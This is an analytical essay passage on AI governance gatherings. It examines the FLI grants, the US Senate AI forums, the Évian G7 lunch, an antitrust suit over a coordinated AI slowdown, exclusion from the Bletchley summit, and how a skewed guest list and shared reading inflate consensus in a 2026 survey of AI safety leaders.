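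The Future of Life Institute ran the competition for the money. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in a first round to researchers at universities and non-profits. It excluded projects that would only make AI more capable and gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". The conference's interest in far more advanced AI thus became a criterion for funding. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a specially convened panel ranked them.

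Nearly 300 applicants entered. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, concluded that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped it review first-round applications. In July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 teams.

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre led by Nick Bostrom, who had been a guest in Puerto Rico. The Cambridge partner was CSER. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. That award was about a fifth of the money, and several other winners had also attended the conference,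 so attendees' projects received more than a fifth in total. The winning projects covered a wide range of subjects, though, including the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and systems that can explain their decisions.

Open Philanthropy thought the panel had chosen well, without undue favour to established academics or to people already in AI safety. It was hardly a neutral judge, since it had helped to pay for the grants and later hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition, to direct its own AI programme. But it also published its complaints. The institute had given it too high an estimate of the number of strong first-round proposals. Finalists heard that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, which may have been one reason some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, was under-represented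 among the winners.

The episode supports the claim about influence better than anything in the Senate does. A few dozen people agreed on research priorities at a private meeting, one rich guest funded the research, and a new academic field developed around the grants.

Musk's funding is much weaker evidence of self-interest. There is no sign that he chose the projects, and the main restriction Open Philanthropy reported was that the institute had to spend his money evenly over three years. The grants paid universities and non-profits for work that companies had little reason to fund. The democratic objection still applies, because a donor can have too much say over a field without profiting from it, and a public agency with the same budget would have had to justify its priorities to a legislature.

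### Who gains from talk of extinction

At the Senate, advice and profit matched more closely. Confino (2023) wrote in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that the executives' recommendations "largely tracked with their companies' interests". Zuckerberg praised open models two months after Meta had released one. In prepared remarks quoted in Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023), he said it was better for American companies to set the standard, in cooperation with the government.

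Self-interested advice can still be right. Krishna, the head of a large firm, warned that licences protect large firms, and critics of regulatory capture give the same warning.

Schumer opened the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Miller that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. The guests also discussed the opposite suspicion, that companies such as OpenAI play up the danger so that regulation will keep competitors out. Attendees said the group quickly dismissed it.

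That dismissal is weak because OpenAI and Anthropic both had people there. Russell's observation is stronger evidence, but he was not neutral, since he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. There is also no public transcript to check his count against.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, made the fullest case that the warnings serve the companies. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, and compares the AI industry to the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead direct attention to a hypothetical catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that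 only the makers of AI can control it.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Musk and other executives signed the pause letter in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of them paused. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. He says that she later pushed to weaken the Act.

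He also concedes that while the executives may have agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, more likely each saw how well the story worked and repeated it. If so, closed meetings did not cause the problem, and opening them to reporters would not solve it.

The earlier history weakens this argument. Guests in Puerto Rico were discussing superhuman AI in 2015, years before the EU proposed its Act, and many of them were academics with no product to protect. The failure to pause does not prove that the signatories were insincere, because a company that stops alone loses ground to the others. Musk is the best example for the cynical reading, because he announced his own AI company four months after the letter, but the EU still adopted the Act in 2024.

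Others in the industry make almost the opposite accusation. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Political campaign groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump say the safety movement holds back American progress and promotes regulation that would favour Anthropic.

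Critics are right that rich technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, were also early investors in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute now funds people who make online videos about the dangers of AI, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

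Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he admits "a real risk" that many of them are too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies, and too close to them. His admission deserves more weight than the attacks from the campaign groups, whose backers have a direct commercial reason to discredit regulation. The donors ought to disclose the conflict of interest their investments create, but those investments do not show that their fears are false or motivated by profit.

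Sacks and Kayser-Bril cannot both be right about the whole industry. Even if warnings about extinction were the AI companies' joint strategy in 2023, by 2026 Meta and OpenAI were funding campaigns against the people who gave those warnings. More plausibly, different companies benefit from different stories, and each side notices only the money behind the other side's story.

### Évian and the antitrust suit

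In June 2026 company leaders went from advising legislators to meeting heads of government. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the French company Mistral to the G7 summit at Évian, along with several start-ups. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call the invitations unprecedented. The executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the G7 leaders over a working lunch. The following month an international commission on AI began work, with both chief executives and heads of state as members.

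Britain had already brought companies and ministers together at Bletchley Park, but the Évian lunch was narrower than Bletchley or the Senate forum, since Tanner and colleagues mention only business leaders as the politicians' guests. The results were mixed for business. The G7 leaders called for chatbots suited to a child's age and for joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse, both of which put demands on companies. They also favoured a common framework over separate national rules, which suits firms that sell in many countries. Their texts left out the Hiroshima process, the G7's own reporting scheme for AI, which their digital ministers' meeting had updated only in May. The texts don't show what anyone said at lunch, or whether they would have been different without it.

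Three months later, customers accused the companies of setting terms among themselves. On 12 September Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that within a week four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argued that the leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors that would leave customers with a worse product for their money.

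The plaintiffs also pointed to a July statement, signed by senior staff at several laboratories, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they also don't mind if the companies ask the government for regulation.

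Much of the alleged agreement consists of public statements, so the complaint does not depend on secrecy. The main question in the suit is whether four leaders who publicly endorse the same idea have made an agreement or only expressed the same opinion. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from holding the same opinion.

Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, by issuing a narrow waiver of antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start the work.

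The argument for the waiver is serious. If each company fears losing the market to its rivals if it slows down alone, none can solve the problem by acting responsibly on its own, and the plaintiffs' preferred remedy would leave all of them racing. The organisers in New Orleans could leave the industry out of a declaration of principles, but negotiations over a slowdown have to include the companies.

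Yet the waiver would also create the kind of meeting Warren and Hawley feared, and one more closed than the Senate's. Amodei wrote that the government would not need to take part. Unless the waiver required otherwise, a few competing firms could discuss limits on their own products without officials, unions or critics in the room.

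## The objection that AI ethicists, workers and the Global South were left out

When the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, campaigners accused it of shutting out the people AI was already harming. Unions and critics had complained before about being left out of talks. The guest list shows that the organisers treated AI ethics researchers, workers and the Global South quite differently, although critics tend to name them together as the missing groups.

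### The letters from outside and inside Bletchley

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; the Open Rights Group, which defends digital rights; and Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities a say over data and AI. Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, listed Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the main American and European union federations among the signatories. The International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, also signed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Another signatory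 was Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council.

The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that had no real place for the communities and workers most affected by AI and in which civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They also thought the agenda was too narrow because it dwelt on remote existential risks from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. They wanted ministers to discuss harms that were already happening. Employers were letting algorithms fire people, lenders were judging applicants by identity or postcode, and police forces were using discredited methods to predict crime.

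Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan the summit, had announced in early October that there would be about 100 places. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he said that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion. He also said that the only companies attending would be those "building the most powerful models", so that governments could scrutinise them properly. The small venue is a poor excuse, since the government chose it. The wish for focus is a better reason, but it explains only the limit on numbers and doesn't address the open letter's concern about who was invited.

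On the first day of the summit, some of the guests published their own letter. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributed it to 11 organisations, but the text in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) has 12 signatures, seven from organisations and five from individuals. The individuals include Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson, who had both advised the Senate that autumn.

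These signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing of AI systems and give regulators the power to punish companies. They did not want firms to "assign and mark their own homework". They admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone AI affected, and they asked governments to bring in more people from outside the Global North. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the letter was not just one faction complaining about another.

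### Who had a place

The government published its list of participating organisations on 31 October, a day after the open letter, so the outsiders had protested without seeing it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 120 governments and organisations besides the British hosts. Each entry counts once, so Google and Google DeepMind count as two. The list gives no delegate numbers, so the total counts organisations rather than people. The table below classes an entry as Global South if it is the government of a Global South country or has its headquarters in one. This definition includes China but excludes Singapore and the rich Gulf states.

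| Part of the list | Entries | From the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 4: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the National University of Córdoba |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | 3: Alibaba, Rise Networks, Tencent |
| Visiting governments | 27 | 8: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda |
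| Multilateral organisations | 7 | Not applicable |

Industry had a third of the entries on the attendee list, fewer than academia and civil society. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies, half of them with headquarters in the United States, and classed 34 as technology companies. The academic and civil society guests were more concentrated geographically, with 35 of the 46 organisations British or American.

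AI ethics research was fairly well represented, at least nominally. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy & Technology all had places. By a rough count, about seven of the 46 organisations were chiefly concerned with present harms and about seven with catastrophic ones. Most of the rest were universities, academies and general think tanks. AI Now and Mozilla had even signed the open letter about the closed meeting.

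No trade union appears on the list, so workers had no representation. The list includes techUK, a trade association that does not build AI models, but not the TUC. Even the first Senate forum had included three union leaders.

Being on the official list did not guarantee much of a hearing. Amba Kak, the director of AI Now, attended both days and addressed ministers and executives on the second. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told them she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today". The official list does not show whether she was right, because it does not record who attended each session. Sunak had just announced that companies would let outsiders test their models before release. Kak welcomed the testing but thought the promise would stay fragile until lawmakers made it binding. She also asked whose safety the summit was about, and wanted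 the discussion to be led by people who represent public interests rather than by firms with a stake in the result.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the Bletchley summit and defended it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He asked whether the right people had been there and answered "of course not", since the subject needs far more than a hundred or so people. But he had met experts from across the world with a wide range of views. He thought the summit's texts were thin on detail, but that it had created a working international policy community, with further meetings already planned in South Korea and France. He also thought the alternative was no meeting at all, because no other country was competing to host a better one.

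This is a good answer to anyone who wishes the summit had never happened, but a weaker one to the TUC, which was asking to attend and would have needed only one seat.

### How a guest list shapes an agenda

An argument about agenda-setting connects the open letter's two charges. People who come to a meeting raise the problems they know. A warehouse worker whose shifts and dismissal depend on software will probably consider that a more important problem than the danger of a machine escaping human control, while a researcher who has studied that danger for ten years will probably do the reverse. If the organisers invite the researcher and not the worker, the officials present will hear only the researcher's priorities and take those back with them, without anyone having had to argue against the worker's.

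Some campaigners believe that the choice of problems also determines who is invited. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* introduced a letter whose signatories included Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google forced her out, and Safiya Noble, a scholar of bias in search engines. The signatories wrote that they were marginalised in consultations on new technology because they discuss "real and present danger and not science fiction". On this account, organisers first decide which problems are serious and then invite people who already work on them, who naturally confirm that the problems are serious.

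The British government described its own method in similar terms. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would gather a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area", meaning frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The government first published this introduction on 25 September, more than five weeks before the summit (UK government, *AI Safety Summit introduction*, 2023).

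Going by the dates, the guests at Bletchley did not choose the subject. Several of the organisations there ranked present harms higher and said so publicly on the first day, but by then they could not change the summit's purpose. Inviting more of them in November would therefore have changed the discussion more than the agenda. To affect the agenda, they needed to be involved in the summer. The government promised chances to contribute beforehand, but the hosts UKTN named for those events were the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, all of which had places at the summit anyway.

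The dispute over priorities had become public seven months earlier, and no closed meeting was involved. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Its title called large language models "stochastic parrots", because they assemble likely sequences of words without understanding them. The four replied within days in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They said the harm came from what people and companies do with automated systems now, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

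Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), they said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

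The four objected that a private institute had framed the question in the pause letter and then collected thousands of signatures for that framing. Secrecy was not the problem, since anyone could sign. If they were right, letting more people into a meeting does little for those who had no part in writing its programme.

A more constructive version of the argument appeared in *Science* that July, in "AI safety on whose terms?" by Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach to safety and wanted more work on "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. For example, engineers can test how often a program that decides welfare claims makes mistakes, but whether a mistake ruins somebody also depends on whether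 the claimant can appeal, how quickly an official responds and whether anyone checks the program's reasons. People who run benefit offices, or depend on them, know things about that system that laboratory tests won't show.

This gives organisers a reason beyond fairness to invite them. Nelson's fellow signatories at Bletchley made the same point when they asked governments to study AI where people use it, and Kak repeated it in her speech. A handful of guests did bring the idea to the summit, but the government had already chosen the summit's subject.

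### Whether a summit may choose its subject

The government's best reply is that it can reasonably hold a meeting about only one kind of risk. Health ministers may hold a conference on pandemics without discussing diabetes, though diabetes is killing people now. Sunak said that people should not be "losing sleep over" extinction, but that governments ought to prepare because the consequences would be so serious. He also wanted the first international statement on the nature of these risks, which is easier to agree on if the subject is narrow. Other bodies could deal with discrimination and surveillance, and many already were.

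The agenda was also somewhat broader than its critics suggested. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) listed election interference, the erosion of social trust and worsening global inequality among the topics. Martin reported polite but fundamental disagreement throughout the discussions among people who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's representatives, and pragmatists like himself. Existential risk dominated some of the sessions he attended, but by no means all.

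Critics can reply that governments have limited time and staff, so choosing one subject means neglecting others. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that she feared such a distraction. The best evidence for her fear comes from Martin, who was defending the summit. He recalled that in earlier decades governments worried in good faith about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and gave less attention to the ordinary software flaws behind large-scale theft and disruption. One analogy does not prove that the same will happen with AI, and progress since 2023 has made dangers from very capable systems look less remote than they did to him. But it does show that attention to one danger can lead governments to neglect others, as his opponents warn.

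The summit's name added to the sense of exclusion. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that the field should cover any effort to prevent harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy, and should judge each effort on its merits. A government may still hold a meeting on frontier models, but if it calls the meeting an AI safety summit, people whose work it leaves out will reasonably suspect that it does not regard their work as safety. Britain's national academies seemed to want to end this division. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK’s AI Safety Summit*, they asked for systems to deal with both immediate effects and longer-term concerns.

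Even a focus on frontier models does not justify the absence of workers. Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who attended and signed the second letter, pointed out that the talks on these models ignored data labellers, who sort and label the material used to train them. Because companies rely on this work to build frontier AI, a union representing data labellers would have had something relevant to say even on the narrowest reading of the agenda.

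### The Global South's separate complaint

AI ethics researchers cannot speak for the Global South. The signatories of the second letter worked in Britain and the United States, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Civil society attendees of the AI Safety Summit urge prioritising regulation* (2023). Their field also underrepresented the Global South. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in 2019 and found that more than a third came from the United States and Britain, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

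The British government did better at including the Global South than at including unions, with eight of the visiting governments coming from the Global South. Inviting China was a difficult decision, which Martin defended by arguing that rules could not be called global without China's agreement. A minister later told the UK Parliament that the 28 governments behind the Bletchley declaration represented a majority of the world's population and economy. China and India together have over a third of the world's population.

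The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven international initiatives outside the UN: principles or statements from the OECD, the G20, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none of them. These included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states.

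The often-quoted companion figure, that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, means very little. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only G7 members could join, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all.

The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends on what the UN body chose to count. The body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, all of which include many more states. It also left out China's efforts. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that workshops for a Chinese governance initiative drew around 40 states, mostly from the Global South, and that a related group on building AI capacity attracted about 100. The 118 countries were therefore absent mainly from initiatives led by rich countries, not from all international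 discussion of AI. A draft presentation published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, also put nine of them among the top 60 AI nations, so not all of them were minor players.

More recent figures are less complete. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still relies on the figure of 118, and adds that only six of the 40 countries in a 2025 index had signed all five of the main declarations on AI safety. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union in the network of government AI safety institutes, and Kenya is the only African country among them.

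Countries that help to draft a treaty do not always sign it either. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) note that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, but that none had signed it by July 2025. They argue that countries are not included if they are only invited to the margins of a meeting or asked to sign a finished text. They want these countries to help start the process, the same demand the AI ethics researchers made about agendas.

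The African Union's 2024 strategy shows what such countries might add. Besides familiar concerns such as bias and unemployment, it covers electronic waste, data centres' water use, and the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental items to Africa's experience of pollution from foreign mining and oil companies. A group of British and American experts could have thought of these issues, but probably would not have put them near the top of their list.

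Governments in the Global South do not fully share the priorities of AI ethics researchers, however, and many of them want more AI, on better terms. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo objected to standards that developing countries had little part in writing. Campaign groups from the same regions emphasise different goals. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for AI development that is led by the Global South, respects human rights and stays within the planet's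 ecological limits. These views differ, so an organiser who invites one guest to represent "the Global South" will hear only one of them.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for inviting these countries may be practical rather than about fairness: rules on AI have to be global to work, because people who want to evade them can move or hide their location. This argument is weaker for the training of the most advanced models, because only a few companies do it, mostly in the United States and China, and an agreement among a few governments could cover most of it. It is much stronger for models that anyone can download and run anywhere.

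### "Community leaders" and everyone else

An organiser could invite people from every group named in these criticisms and still leave out ordinary people. In *Workshopping AI*, Rasky (2022) studied a Canadian programme that tried to do something like this and concluded that it had left them out.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) ran a programme of "AI & Society" workshops, which the Canadian government funded as part of its national AI strategy. In 2018 CIFAR asked researchers around the world to propose workshops, and received 39 proposals from 21 countries. It held ten workshops in eight cities between March 2019 and January 2020, with about 25 participants in each. The subjects included health care, elections, children and Indigenous communities. CIFAR described the workshops as open to people with different ethnic and religious backgrounds, career stages and "personal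 lived experiences".

According to Rasky, the organisers sought out "thought leaders", "community leaders", academics, civil servants and activists. He found no sign that they had invited anyone without professional expertise or a position of influence. He argues that this wastes knowledge, because people who live with a technology notice effects that specialists miss, and can tell developers whether an explanation of an algorithm makes sense to a non-programmer. One of the participants' own recommendations was that developers should involve the people affected by a system in its design.

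Rasky worked from CIFAR's own reports, which give few details about who took part, so his claim that the workshops had no lay participants goes further than his evidence supports. He also says that everyone present had considerable political and economic power, which is hard to believe of every activist. And he does not show that lay people would have reached different conclusions. But his main point still holds. A leader who speaks for a community is usually someone with the time, confidence and contacts to attend meetings, and may have more in common with the other guests than with the rest of the community.

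The same difficulty affects the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The UN's *Panel Members* lists 40 people, including eight from African countries, but four of those eight hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. These four may know their home countries very well, and the UN chose them as scientists rather than as delegates. Still, counting members by nationality overstates how many live with the conditions that critics want represented.

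Unions are a partial exception, since their members elect the leaders and can replace them. A rights group answers mainly to its board and funders, and a "community leader" may answer to nobody. The absence of unions from Bletchley is therefore harder to excuse than the small number of campaign groups. However, a union speaks only for its own members, and many people who work with AI, including most data labellers, do not belong to one.

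According to Rasky, the gap in Canada arose because the people who led the workshops were mostly researchers at prestigious institutions and recruited from their own professional networks.

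## The objection that a small network polls itself

People inside AI safety make a similar complaint about their own field. Many of them work on existential risk and don't object to the subject, but they do object when organisers poll like-minded guests and report the answers as the field's opinion. This can mislead even when the organisers have no bad motive.

The main example is the survey from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the work on existential risk.

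### What 59 guests answered

In February 2026, before the summit, the organisers surveyed the guests on how likely a catastrophe was, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and where the field should put its resources. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it. They published the answers of the 59 guests who agreed to share them.

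The median guest saw a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine guests put the chance at 70% or more. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median guest thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and half the guests chose a year between 2031 and 2036.

The first of these questions combines extinction and disempowerment, and the guests disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another would not call a future disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. So the 25% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

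Of the 59 guests, 43 (73%) wanted more work on "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less work) to +2 (much more), human takeover averaged +0.78, while takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, averaged −0.14. The guests who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and the rest leaned towards less. The organisers also asked guests to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy.

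The organisers also listed points of "broad consensus", such as that the field is short of talent rather than money. They took these points from memos that guests had written for one another, but did not hold a vote on them or say how many memos took each position. The Asilomar organisers, by contrast, required each principle to have the support of 90% of their guests.

### The argument in the comments

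A commenter named Jan described the process as an echo chamber. Jan wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular group's ideas, told them to read memos by some of that group's most central members, polled them, and presented the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" agree on. Jan named the group after effective altruism and two offices where many of its members work, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that it accounted for about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

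One of the organisers replied to each point. On the guest list, the organiser accepted the description as fair for an event about existential risk. A third commenter objected that this missed Jan's point, because several other schools of thought also say they care about existential risk. The commenter listed five:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- people around Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development
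- academic researchers in machine learning
- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions affect one another
- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

Someone who had attended the summit estimated that about two and a half of the five had a decent presence there.

The third commenter had expected roughly that, and thought it mattered more whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from each school, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky from the MIRI group. The commenter guessed that the summit would be middling by this measure, and doubted that any gathering of that size could consist of leaders, since each school has only a few. No single guest list could satisfy both this complaint and Jan's, which calls for a wider sample rather than a narrower one. But the organisers could have said which group they meant to describe.

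Jan had pointed out that several widely read memos by high-status people promoted the risk of human takeover as a priority, and that the organisers had put them on the reading list. The organiser agreed that some of the most popular memos made this case, that the agenda included talks on it, and that some guests had seen both before answering the survey. But the organisers had chosen which memos to highlight only at the beginning, and soon ranked them by guests' votes. Guests voted heavily for memos about the dangers of AI that does what its controllers want, and gave fewer votes to some the organisers had highlighted. The organiser also thought many guests had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, but did not have the full data.

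The voting is good evidence that the organisers did not impose a conclusion, but it does not make the guests' answers independent. People tend to vote for memos they agree with, so the most popular opinion gets the most readers. If the organisers recorded when each guest answered, they could compare early answers on human takeover with later ones.

Jan also thought the question about resources was unclear. It asked whether the field should spend more or less "on the current margin". A guest who wanted the whole field to grow could answer "more" to everything, while a guest who imagined a fixed budget had to answer "less" to something. If Jan is right, the −0.14 for misaligned AI may partly reflect how guests read the question and does not show that they thought the danger was small.

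The organiser said that the list of agreed points fairly reflected the survey and the memos, and that the main lesson was how widely leaders' views varied. The published summary had already warned that people who work on existential risk have usually decided that it deserves attention, and that leaving out guests who refused consent added further bias. Careful readers therefore had the warnings they needed, but the title described the views only as those of "AI safety leaders".

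That title is stronger than the summit's invitations were designed to support, at least if the organisers chose guests as they had three years earlier. According to *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023), a committee of eight picked some of the roughly 160 guests for their work and for how helpful they might be to the others. The organisers also asked about 25 people to recommend less well-known contacts. They said they were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. Guests chosen this way are a poor sample of leaders, though the method is sensible for introducing people to one another.

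### How a guest list turns 48% into 84%

A worked example shows how large the effect of a guest list can be. Its numbers are invented, apart from the 30%, which is Jan's guess. Suppose that 30% of a field belongs to one school of thought, and that 90% of this school supports some proposal. Among the other 70% of the field, only 30% support it. Support in the whole field is then:

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.48, or 48%

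Now suppose that an organiser draws 90% of the guests from the first school and 10% from everyone else. Even if the guests are typical of the groups they come from, support at the meeting is:

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.84, or 84%

A proposal that just under half the field supports has near-consensus support among the guests, although they all answered honestly and nobody changed their mind. Inviting ten times as many people in the same proportions would still show 84% support.

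The 36-point gap is the product of two differences (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The school's share of the guests is 60 points higher than its share of the field, and its support for the proposal is 60 points higher than everyone else's. If either difference is small, the distortion is small too, so an unbalanced guest list does little harm on a question where the schools agree. A more balanced list also helps a good deal. If the school supplied 60% of the guests instead of 90%, support at the meeting would be 66%.

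An organiser can correct for the imbalance by reporting each school's answers separately and weighting them by the school's real size. But if 90% of the 59 guests came from the dominant school, only about six would come from outside it, and those six would have to represent 70% of the field. People would also have to agree on what the schools are and how large each one is. The organisers of the summit did not publish the guest list, so outsiders cannot do this calculation and have to rely on estimates such as Jan's 30% or the guest's two and a half schools out of five.

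### How shared reading shrinks a sample

Jan's complaint about the memos would still apply even if the organisers had balanced the schools perfectly. People who rely on the same sources tend to make the same mistakes, so adding up their opinions counts some of the evidence more than once.

Statisticians can put a number on this. Let *n* be the number of people who answer and *r* the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If *r* is 0, one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and if *r* is 1 everybody makes the same error. The average of *n* such answers is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

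n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 59 guests and a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, the survey would provide only as much information as about nine independent opinions. The calculation is 59 / (1 + 58 × 0.1) = 59 / 6.8, or about 9.

Nobody has measured *r* for the summit, and 0.1 is only an illustration. The table shows how the result changes with other values of *r* and with the 160 guests of the 2023 summit.

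| Correlation between two guests' errors | Independent opinions from 59 answers | Independent opinions from 160 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 160 |
| 0.02 | 27 | 38 |
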